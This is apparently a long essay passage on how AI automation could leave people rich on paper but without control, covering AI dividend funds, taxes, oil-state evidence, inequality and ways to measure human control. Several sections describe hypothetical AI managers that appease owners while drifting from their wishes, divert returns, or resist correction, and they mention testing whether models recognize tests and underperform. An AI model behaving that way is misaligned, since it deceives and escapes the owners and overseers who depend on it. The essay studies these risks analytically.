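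The most ambitious plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, according to the campaign group MoveOn's *Tell Congress* (2026). The tax would give the public a 50% stake. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and that an initial 5% dividend would give everyone in the country $1,000. The bill also sets aside money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Most Americans support making AI firms hand over half their stock, according to Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*.

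The plan would replace only about 2% of wages. A 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly 1% of American GDP, and employees receive about half of the country's income. The dividend could grow, since the companies would presumably be worth much more if their systems took over most work.

President Trump has also warmed to public ownership. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him saying that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but as of June there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered reports of an offer much smaller than the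 50% Sanders wants. At OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $125 per American. If the stake paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of Parliament Liam Byrne (2026) proposed a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it.

Supporters of these funds often cite Norway and Alaska, which built theirs on oil. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries behind such funds. One difference is that an oil field cannot move and keeps some value whoever runs it, whereas much of an AI company's value depends on staff who can leave and profits that may never arrive.

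A government could tax AI directly instead of relying on shares. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on AI revenue. Mowshowitz supports trying this, but asks in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* how anyone would distinguish that revenue from human income once most people work under AI direction. If a consultant reads out advice that an AI system wrote, the firm can report the fee as human income. A tax on compute would avoid that problem, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can trace who or what produced the advice. But if better software let a firm do the same work with a tenth of the compute, the firm would owe only a tenth of the tax.

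### Checks that depend on AI companies' share prices

Public ownership could give people some control as well as money. McNeal reports that the commission in Sanders's bill would be able to block company decisions that hurt the American people. A cash payment comes with no such power, so two policies that each pay people $1,000 could leave them with very different amounts of influence.

A public stake also gives voters a reason not to use that influence. Suppose the commission considered a safety rule that would halve the value of the AI companies. If the payout rate stayed at 5%, everyone's check would fall from $1,000 to $500. At today's incomes, many people might accept that. If the check were $30,000 and people had no wages, very few would accept losing half of it. The government would have the same conflict of interest, since it would regulate the companies whose profits it needed.

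*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Critch's fictional companies give away houses for similar reasons, but a share of profits is a more durable gift because the recipients then want the companies to grow.

### Why governments might stop needing their citizens

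Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that payments could weaken people's control over the state. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, work and fight wars. They had to build schools to get skilled workers, and they had reason to extend political rights if they wanted a motivated army. Even dictators need police officers, who can refuse to shoot. If AI does this work and its profits fund the budget, a government loses much less by ignoring its people.

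Redistribution could make citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Today a government that mistreats its nurses risks losing the staff who run its hospitals. If machines run the hospitals and former nurses live on a basic income, the government can threaten to stop their payments, and they have little to threaten in return. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to fix the economy makes people more dependent on the state when it has less reason to serve them.

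Some writers call a closely related idea the intelligence curse. They argue that powerful institutions invest in people because people either produce something valuable or can threaten those institutions' hold on power. Advanced AI would weaken the first reason for both companies and governments. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a state that no longer needed skilled workers would have less reason to pay for schools. These writers doubt that the payments would arrive at all, so they are more pessimistic than people who worry about comfortable dependence.

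Another proposal is to track where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied about 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. A rise toward the share that oil supplies in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (about 75%) would mean that the state was coming to depend less on its people, a change that household incomes could conceal.

Mowshowitz doubts that citizens' leverage depends so much on paying taxes. In 2012 the American presidential candidate Mitt Romney complained that 47% of Americans paid no income tax, but those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks the need for workers matters more, and AI would remove that need whatever happened to taxes.

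Retired people are a better counterexample, because they have neither jobs nor military power and live largely on public payments, yet politicians fear them. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, considers this the most likely reason that people might keep their political power after AI has taken over the work. Institutions could carry on because everyone who matters prefers stability, though Borretti thinks this arrangement would be fragile. Retired people also live among workers, many of whom are their children and most of whom expect to retire, so their influence may depend on people the economy still needs. There is no precedent for what happens to pensions in a country where everyone is retired.

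### What happened in countries that live on oil

The nearest real examples are rentier states, which get much of their revenue from selling oil or another resource abroad. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* recounts Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 observation that such governments could expand without taxing their citizens, and so could afford to bribe some opponents and coerce others. Later scholars described the result as "no representation without taxation", reversing the old slogan.

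In a review of the research, Michael Ross (2015) finds strong evidence that oil wealth helps dictatorships survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. The usual explanation is that oil money lets rulers cut taxes and spend more on the public, which reduces dissent.

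An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia tested part of this explanation. Prompting people to think of public money as taxes made them monitor officials more closely, while presenting it as a windfall did not. This supports the worry about AI dividends, because a check from a fund might feel like a windfall even if the recipients legally owned the fund. But the experiment covered only one district, and monitoring a village official is very different from controlling an economy.

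Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea that resource wealth promotes authoritarian rule. Comparing countries that have oil with those that don't can mislead, because they differ in many other ways that could affect their politics. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found no link between greater reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

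Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. They also point out that many oil states grew more democratic over time, but most countries without oil did so faster.

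They attribute the timing to a change in who received the profits. Until the 1970s, a few large Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and the money went to the rulers. If this account is right, oil began to protect dictators only when the state captured the profits, and a large tax on AI is also meant to capture profits for the state. A country where AI companies kept all their profits would have a different problem, but its government would still need other taxpayers.

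Even this narrower version is disputed. Smith and Waldner think the curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they find no evidence of it once they correct for the unusual way those small states survived. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic, as did Indonesia, and in some places oil money may have helped new democracies last.

The evidence is more reassuring for people who already live in a democracy. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies and harms poor ones. Seven studies of regions within countries, including two of the United States, all find that windfalls help elected officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, windfalls were also associated with less educated candidates for mayor. This research suggests that windfalls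 protect whoever already holds power, which is a more serious problem under a dictator than under an elected government.

Countries with similar oil windfalls have also differed widely in how much their citizens benefited. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers and resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. One explanation is that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. If so, AI that made revolts easy to predict and put down would remove a reason for rulers to pay citizens, as well as a way for citizens to object.

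### Norway and Alaska

Norway is the best evidence that a country can live partly on a windfall and keep its democracy. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. The state also still needs its citizens, because most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and Norwegians staff its schools, hospitals and army. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can handle a windfall, but not that they would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens' work.

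Alaska's payments resemble the proposed AI dividends more closely, because they go directly to people. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Alaskans still have elections, although the US Constitution and federal courts would make it difficult to abolish them in any case.

Alaskans have lost some of their dividend. When oil prices were low in 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut it to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have paid. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount, because the legislature had to approve the money each year. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised bigger checks, but later dividends still mostly fell short of the old formula.

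Alaskans reacted quickly to a smaller check, but they were reacting to the amount. If a fund kept paying in full while its managers lost all say over the companies it owned, its beneficiaries would have no comparable reason to protest.

### Who would collect the tax

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests a tax of more than 50% on AI income. In the example of fivefold growth, this tax could preserve workers' original 60% share of income. Davidson also expects only a few AI companies and countries to lead, which would make coordination easier and let tax offices audit each company more thoroughly.

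But the people who run those few companies would have a strong interest in avoiding the tax and unusual means of doing so. Davidson accepts that governments would have less incentive to serve citizens whose labor had no economic value, and that power could pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. Because this group is human, Davidson doesn't count the outcome as the disempowerment of humanity. However, the human ability to tax AI would do little for everyone else if the people who had to vote for the tax would also have to pay it.

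Collecting the tax also takes auditors who can find the income, courts that will rule against companies, and police who can seize property. If AI systems do all these jobs, the tax depends on whether those systems still follow public instructions. Davidson's case assumes they broadly do, because the AI in it reliably serves the people it works for. That assumption is reasonable for some purposes, but it means the tax can't be a backup if control fails.

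As long as elected governments can raise the tax rate on AI-run companies, audit their accounts and shut down any that refuse to pay, the payments are evidence that people have kept some control. If the companies became too powerful to tax, they might keep paying for a while to avoid trouble, and households would see no change in their monthly deposits.

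## Asset ownership: capital income, inequality and what owners control

People who own shares in AI companies already own the profits, so they don't need a government to tax those companies for them. If machines did all the work, capital income could replace wages without anyone having to vote for it.

### Why income might keep going to people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson disputes Kulveit and colleagues' inference that people's share of the economy will shrink when they lose their wages. Davidson argues that when AI systems work without pay, everything they produce goes to their owners, who are human. If wages fall from 60% of income to nothing, capital income rises from 40% to 100%, so people still receive all the income.

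Davidson thinks the argument could hold even if AI systems earned wages, because they are easy to copy. Suppose an AI system earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Running more copies would be profitable, and competition among them would push the wage down to about $1, just enough to pay for chips and electricity. The systems couldn't save anything to buy property. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would force people to give up ownership. Someone who lets AI systems invest without supervision can still keep the legal title to whatever the systems earn.

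One reader of "Gradual Disempowerment" compared future humans to retirees, who can live on their savings and investments because the law protects them, even though everyone else could easily overpower them. Another asked whether people's investments would earn as much as those of AI systems. If people's investments earned less, AI systems that could own property would eventually own nearly everything.

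### Equal ownership and American ownership

Capital income can hide the decline of work, depending on who owns the capital. In the earlier example, output grows from 100 to 500 and labor's share falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages, which we assume 100 people split evenly, fall from 60 to 50, while capital income rises from 40 to 450.

If everyone owns the same amount of capital, each person's income rises from 1 to 5, and there is no inequality before or after. If pay had been unequal beforehand, inequality would fall, because most income would now come from capital, which everyone owns equally. Official statistics would show record incomes and no widening gap between rich and poor, and only labor's share of income would look unusual.

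Stock ownership in the United States, by contrast, is concentrated. The Federal Reserve estimates who owns the country's wealth each quarter by combining national totals with a household survey (*Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*). It estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 the poorer half of households held 1.1% of stocks and mutual funds (*Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*) and the next 40% held 11.6%, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1% held $28.3 trillion (*Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*) and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion (*Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*), so the top 1% owned about half of all stock.

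The table repeats the example with capital income divided in these proportions.

| Group | Share of stock | Income before (of 100) | Income after (of 500) | Share of income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 1.1% | 30.4 | 30.0 | 6% |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | 28.6 | 72.2 | 14% |
| Next 9% | 37.1% | 20.2 | 171.5 | 34% |
| Top 1% | 50.2% | 20.7 | 226.4 | 45% |

The economy becomes five times as large, but the poorer half earn almost exactly what they did before. The top 1% receive about eleven times as much income as before, and their share of all income rises from 21% to 45%. People would almost certainly notice this.

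If wages disappeared, the poorer half's income would fall by 82%, to 5.5. The economy would have to grow about 28-fold before their dividends alone replaced their old income.

The example treats all capital as stock, which overstates the concentration. When homes and other assets are included, the top 1% hold 32.5% of U.S. household wealth and the poorer half hold 2.3% (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). But a house in Kansas City would probably earn little in an economy run by AI, so stock ownership may better indicate who would gain.

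People own everything in both the equal economy and the American one. The difference in inequality shows only how they divide the income among themselves, not whether they direct the companies that produce it.

### Wealth inequality as a warning

Wealth inequality is already rising, and newspapers report it. The top 1% held 31.7% of American wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Second World War, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Beren reports a higher figure, 32.5%. The gap is also widening among the rich. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68%.

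Rising share prices explain most of the recent increase. *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (Axios, 2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, and describes the rally as AI-driven. AI may therefore be widening the gap, but it would be doing so by raising the value of shares in companies that people still run.

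Most of the concentration in stock ownership happened before mid-2019. Households in the top half but outside the top tenth held 21.2% of stocks in the third quarter of 2002 and 11.0% by mid-2019, and their share has risen slightly since. People ran the companies throughout that decline, so wealth inequality is as prone as labor's share of income to falsely signal a loss of human control.

Share prices could also hide a rise in owners' income. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 if investors want a return of 5%. Suppose AI doubles the payment to $10, but fast growth elsewhere leads investors to want 15%. The share is then worth only about $67, so the owner's measured wealth has fallen by a third even though their income has doubled.

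The accounts show a jump in share prices within months, but they could take much longer to show a change in who owns the shares. This is because the Federal Reserve surveys households only every three years and forecasts each group's holdings for the quarters since the latest survey.

### "Capital in the 22nd Century"

The best-known prediction that AI will produce extreme inequality comes from Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published at the end of 2025. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In his account, only large shocks, such as wars or spendthrift heirs, interrupt the process.

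Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. In their account, as the rich accumulated capital, each additional machine earned less, because a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. Workers earned more because they became scarcer relative to machines. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would end this pattern. Owners could then keep accumulating capital without each addition earning less, and nearly all income would go to them.

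They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, they estimate, well over 0.9 for public stock. Their estimate uses 2023 figures in which households between the 50th and 90th percentiles hold only 6% of public stock, about half the share in the Federal Reserve's series for that year. With the Federal Reserve's figures, the coefficient is still about 0.87 if holdings are equal within each group.

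If all income came from capital and people owned stock as unequally as they do now, the Gini coefficient for income might be around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality could keep growing because the rich can invest in assets that others can't. Many AI companies are private, and ordinary savers have no direct way to invest in them. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If large investors earned 8% a year and everyone else earned 5%, a large investor's dollar would grow to four times as much as anyone else's over 50 years.

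With full automation, families and countries would also lose their usual ways of catching up. Today someone who inherits nothing can work, and a poor country can import machinery that makes its workers more productive. Without these options, a family that spent its fortune could probably never rebuild it, and each country's income would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep tax on capital, coordinated among countries, could prevent this. They expect the tax to be hard to enforce because capital would move so fast. At returns of 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into the country with the lower tax needs about a decade to hold twice as much capital there as in the other country. At returns of 100% a year, it takes at most a year.

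If the inequality projection is right, it supports the visibility reply, because a rise in the income Gini from 0.42 to 0.95 would be one of the most conspicuous changes ever recorded in economic statistics.

### Objections to the essay

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It would do so only if machines could replace people perfectly, or if capital kept growing forever relative to labor. For capital to keep growing that way, returns would have to stay high enough to compensate investors for waiting and for the machines' depreciation, however many machines already existed. Rapid progress makes this harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. An investor who wants 4% a year after depreciation needs a return of about 14% from a machine that loses 10% of its value annually, but 34% from one that loses 30%, the depreciation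 rate Trammell and Patel cite for AI chips.

Capital's share might therefore settle at 60% or 70%. Albrecht also argues that taxing capital while people still worked would lower their earnings, since they would have less equipment. Both points are reasonable, but the signal would remain, because with American stock ownership and a capital share of 70%, the top 1% in the earlier example would still take 35% of all income.

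Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but considers the premises absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people will go on owning most capital, that courts will uphold their claims to it, and that they will invest sensibly in a world full of minds much better than theirs. Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect any of this. If AI systems can own property, those that set out to accumulate it should end up with nearly all of it. If they can't, AI-run firms may find it difficult to trade at all.

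Jan Kulveit, first author of "Gradual Disempowerment", explains how people's share of capital could shrink even if nobody confiscated anything. Fast technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and outsiders can't easily tell which will matter. A family that owned a share in every carriage maker in 1900 would not have owned much of the car industry. Index funds don't solve this, since they can't include assets that their managers don't know about or can't buy, and AI systems would usually identify new assets first.

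Davidson would presumably answer that the new assets also need owners, and that AI systems working for people would buy them on those people's behalf. The disagreement is then about whom the systems invest for. In the strongest case Davidson makes for the other side, people come to think it's fine for AI systems to spend some resources on their own preferences, and careful investors who object become a shrinking minority.

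Inequality statistics would largely miss this kind of loss, because the Federal Reserve's accounts divide up only household wealth. Suppose households own all 100 units of wealth in an economy. Wealth then grows to 1,000 units, and companies that answer to no human shareholder own 700 of them. If every household's wealth has tripled, the top 1% still hold 32.5% of household wealth and the poorer half still hold 2.3%, even though households' share of all wealth has fallen from 100% to 30%.

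Inequality is therefore a better sign that some people are losing out to others than that people are losing out to machines. The extreme Gini coefficients in Trammell and Patel's forecast depend on a few human owners keeping their claim to everything.

Property rights also need someone to enforce them. Trammell and Patel argue that ordinary people could keep a say in government after their work lost its value, because power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as to produce them. Kulveit replies that the weapons they have in mind, such as engineered viruses, mainly threaten other people. They would be little use against a state that ran on machines, and they would give it a reason to see a large free population as a danger.

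### How fast owners lose ground by spending

Even owners with secure property could end up with a smaller share of the world's wealth if they spent more of their income than others did. Critch worries that firms whose only goal is growth would outcompete those that use resources for human purposes. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, replied that this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that an owner who saves 95% of income while the average owner saves 99% would lose about half their share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

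The loss is probably smaller. If everyone earns the same return, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, which gives

share kept = (growth of the economy)^(your saving rate ÷ average saving rate − 1)

With a saving rate of 95%, you would keep 10,000^(−0.04), or about 69%, of your original share. To lose half, you would have to spend more than 5% of your income, for instance by spending some of the wealth itself. Either way, you would be thousands of times richer and still own at least half of your original share. Christiano adds that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

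But the calculation is reassuring only for people who save nearly everything. The same formula gives very different results for ordinary households.

| Saving rate | Wealth grows | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 10% | 2.5-fold | 0.03% |

A family that lives on its dividends and saves a tenth of them ends up two and a half times as rich, but its share falls to about one four-thousandth of what it was. The family would have no obvious reason to complain. It would have lost relative power without any theft, rebellion or misbehaving AI, although it could have slowed the loss by spending less.

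Lower returns work the same way. After 10,000-fold growth, an owner who saves as much as everyone else but earns half the return keeps only 1% of the original share, so the reader's question about retirees' investments matters a great deal. Dishonest managers would have a similar effect. If AI systems diverted 5% of all returns into their own ventures and owners reinvested the rest, people would still own 63% of the economy after the same growth, but they would own only 1% if the systems diverted half.

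### What boards can still make managers do

Owning most of the economy would not help much if owners could no longer tell companies what to do. In his exchange with Christiano, Critch describes how owners could lose that control while keeping their shares. A company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive and corrects decisions it dislikes. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals that skip them grow faster, so the board tells the chief executive to check in less often. The chief executive may warn that the results will drift from what the board wants, but the board accepts this because its competitors are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never agree to do so.

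Christiano finds it puzzling that shareholders do so badly in Critch's story. A company that served them well would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its profits, but it would hand over the proceeds when they asked. It would also have every reason to explain the danger to its board, since the machines lose too if things go wrong. Christiano concludes that Critch's managers are misaligned, meaning they don't try to do what their owners want. A manager that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of this problem, and the remedy is to build better managers.

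Critch replies that alignment comes in degrees. A company might make a million decisions that are each very slightly wrong, and 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This comparison assumes that the errors compound and that nobody corrects them. An owner who reviewed the results once a year could undo that year's drift, if the manager still accepted correction.

Christiano seems right that a manager who won't return the owners' property is misaligned, regardless of competition. But it doesn't follow that companies would avoid such managers. If supervision is expensive and its benefits take years to appear, a board could knowingly choose a slightly unreliable manager, and so could its rivals. Governments might intervene before the drift went too far, but the boards in Critch's story would not.

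Another participant in the discussion pointed out that even a perfectly obedient manager may have the wrong instructions, since companies usually try to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. Suppose a woman's pension fund owns AI companies that outbid farms for water. Her shares earn an extra $500 a year, but her food costs $800 more. She would be better off if all the companies stopped, but a company that stopped alone would only lose its profits to the others.

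Owners can lose influence while staying rich, like the kings who became figureheads. The reader who compared humanity with retirees observed that aristocrats lost power as industry grew, although many didn't become poorer. That reader considered this a hopeful precedent because most other people gained.

Dividends and share prices would be a poor measure of how much control the owners of AI-run industry still had. A single shareholder can get cash by selling to someone else, but this only changes who owns the shares. Human owners as a group can use their wealth only if companies devote less of their output to new machines and produce more for people. If companies reinvested 99% of their profits, their owners could be very rich on paper for decades before anyone learned whether automated managers would carry out an order to pay them.

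## Rising consumption with a shrinking human share, and how control could be measured directly

If companies paid their owners a bit more every year, the owners would have little reason to test their automated managers. Suppose people consume 70 of the 100 units an economy produces. This is about right for the United States, where Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at a fairly stable 70% of GDP. Human consumption then grows by 3% a year, while AI-run industry makes total output grow by 30%. The human consumption share, the fraction of total output that goes to goods and services people use, is multiplied each year by 1.03 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.79. It halves roughly every three years.

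| Year | Total output | Human consumption | Human consumption share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 1 | 130 | 72 | 55% |
| 3 | 220 | 76 | 35% |
| 6 | 483 | 84 | 17% |
| 9 | 1,060 | 91 | 9% |
| 18 | 11,246 | 119 | 1% |

After 18 years, people consume 1.7 times as much as at the start, but this is only 1% of what the economy produces. If every household's consumption grows at the same rate, no household has a loss to complain about. In the four years between two presidential elections, consumption would rise by 13% while the human share fell from 70% to 28%, and voters asked whether they were better off than four years earlier would say yes.

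### What the national accounts would show

A skeptic can answer that statisticians would see this immediately, because every quarter they divide GDP into consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. In the example, the consumption share falls by almost 15 percentage points in the first year. Even the Second World War took several years to push US household consumption from about 70% of GDP to about 50%.

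The skeptic seems right that economists would notice, but they would describe what they saw as an investment boom, which most people consider good news. Household consumption can also be a low share of output without any loss of human control. Chinese households, for example, consume only about 40% of their country's output because China invests so much.

Published figures could also miss a fall in the human share. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that ends up almost entirely devoted to AI operations, including calculations people can't understand, for goals that don't matter to them. GDP counts only final products, so when one company buys computing from another to run its business, statisticians treat the purchase as a cost and leave it out. Suppose people consume 100, companies build new machines worth 100, and AI-run firms spend another 800 buying computing from each other for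 their own purposes. GDP is only 200, so the human share appears to be 50%, although people get just 10% of what the economy makes. Statisticians would catch some of this if they classified the computing as research, which counts as investment. Gross output, which adds up all sales, would catch the rest, but it also counts some products twice. Flour, for example, is counted when the mill sells it and again in the price of bread.

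Falling prices could also hide the change, because the table is based on quantities and the usual published shares are based on spending. If the quantity of everything other than human consumption grew by 30% a year but its price fell by 21% a year relative to consumer goods, spending on it would grow by only 3% a year, and the human share would stay at 70% indefinitely. A 21% annual price fall, which lets a dollar buy about 26% more each year, is well within the range for microprocessors in recent decades.

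Other errors would make the loss look worse than it was. New houses count as investment in the national accounts, so the free houses in Critch's story would lower the consumption share even as people moved into them. Consumer spending also leaves out public schools and much public health care. A useful measure of the human consumption share would have to include all of these, and someone would have to decide which roads and power stations were for people.

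### Investment that people could spend later

Even an accurate figure wouldn't show whether people had lost control, because people can invest now to consume more later. As Christiano told Critch, even a company that served its owners well would reinvest most of its profits. If people in the example could direct half of output to themselves in year 18, they would consume 80 times as much as at the start.

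Critch agrees about the investment but thinks people could not survive in an economy devoted entirely to it. They disagree about whether anyone could still stop the investment and start consuming.

The growth of consumption gives a clue. A standard rule in economics says that people who can freely choose when to spend will plan for

consumption growth = (return on savings − impatience) ÷ dislike of uneven consumption

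Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future. Economists often put the dislike of uneven consumption at around 2, and a higher number means that people are less willing to live modestly now in order to live lavishly later. If owners earn 30% a year and discount the future by 2%, they should plan for consumption growth of (30% − 2%) ÷ 2, or 14% a year, and consume more than ten times as much after 18 years. For them to choose growth of only 3%, their dislike of uneven consumption would have to be above 9, which is far outside the usual range.

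Slow consumption growth alongside enormous returns is therefore some evidence that most people don't own the industry or can't access its earnings. It is weaker evidence about who controls the industry, because a few human billionaires might own everything and have nothing more they want to buy. Real savers also don't follow the formula very closely. They may be cautious or enjoy watching their balance grow.

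### Serving people or appeasing them

In Critch's story, even the board members of automated companies can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Both kinds of company would deliver cheap goods and pay dividends. But a company that serves people gives them what they ask for, within its means, while one that appeases them gives just enough to stop them from interfering, and gives less as they lose the ability to interfere.

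One could look for this difference by comparing how a company treats people with and without leverage over it. Suppose one town can revoke a data center's permit and a similar town has signed away that right. If the first town keeps getting new parks and cheap electricity while the second gets nothing after signing, the company looks like an appeaser. This evidence is limited because companies run by people also treat customers better when those customers can leave.

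Owners could also test their control by ordering companies to make more consumer goods. In year 9 of the example, 969 units of output go to something other than human consumption, and redirecting a tenth of that to consumer goods would roughly double human consumption. Even loyal managers would need time to convert factories, so owners and managers should agree on a schedule beforehand. If the goods never came, or the managers kept finding new reasons for delay, owners would learn that they may have lost control while industry was still a tenth of its year 18 size.

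If the goods did come, owners would learn less, because a company that was only appeasing them would also deliver as long as refusing seemed more dangerous. Its behavior would differ most from that of a company under human control once people could no longer punish it, and by then it would be too late to use the result. Unannounced checks would help somewhat, especially on decisions that managers don't expect anyone to review. AI developers already face a version of this problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of whether its model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

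### Counting what AI systems earn, decide and spend

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that don't depend on how well people live: AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems; and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. They admit that measuring disempowerment is hard, partly because there is no outside standard for how well an economy serves people.

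AI's share of GDP would be difficult even to define. Suppose a consultant produces work worth 100 alone and 300 with an AI system that can't do the job by itself. Removing the AI would eliminate 200 of the value, while removing the consultant would eliminate all 300. These contributions add up to 500, so any division of the 300 is a convention, and companies would lobby for the one that lowered their taxes. A high share also wouldn't show that people had lost control, just as a count of how much work AI does wouldn't.

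The fraction of major decisions made by humans is a closer measure of control, but it depends on what counts as major and who counts as the decision maker. If regulators counted every purchase of $10 million or more, a company could split a $10 million purchase into a hundred purchases of $100,000. If they counted a decision as human whenever a person signed it, companies could hire people to sign what the AI systems decided. Honest companies could also produce a misleading figure. A board might choose the site of every new factory from a list of three drawn up by an AI system that had already ruled out the sites the board would have preferred.

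One advantage of measuring unsupervised spending, the money AI agents pay out without anyone's approval, is that payments leave records. The measure would exclude what people spend on AI, which can already be large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, but this would not count because the researchers chose to run the agents. A single click that approves a month of payments could make nearly all of the agents' spending look supervised. To check for this, auditors could ask approvers a few days later what they had approved and why.

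### How much software work still needs a person

Software companies already publish figures on how much of their work people do. This share is especially important in AI development, which determines what later AI systems will be like. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating this research. Some observers think full automation could make AI harder for people to understand and control, while others see today's use of AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

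Google's October 2026 report found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although AI was taking over some parts of the work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024. The 88% and 75% figures can both be right, because a person can steer or contribute to a change whose code AI writes. If both percentages were shares of the same code changes, at least 63% of changes would be written by AI and still need a person to steer or contribute.

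The 88% figure is the better measure of control, but it counts a change as steered by a person whether that person spent a day designing it or typed one sentence. It could therefore stay at 88% for years while people's typical contribution shrank from a day of design work to one sentence. It also gives correcting a typo the same weight as redesigning the security system.

Companies also have reasons to push such figures up or down. Meta aimed to have AI agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups in late 2025, according to internal documents described in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Engineers with a target like that might use an agent for changes they could make faster themselves, which would exaggerate AI's role. A legal minimum for human involvement would have the opposite effect. Executives' remarks are even less reliable. Redwood Research's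 *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed reports in 2025 that Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code had already come true at Anthropic.

Google's accounts are hard to reconcile. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in November that AI's help in improving itself was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu also said people would keep oversight. The October report covered the first of four models Google released within five weeks, so the situation may have changed since then, or the two statements may use different standards. An outside auditor with access to the same records could find out which explanation is right.

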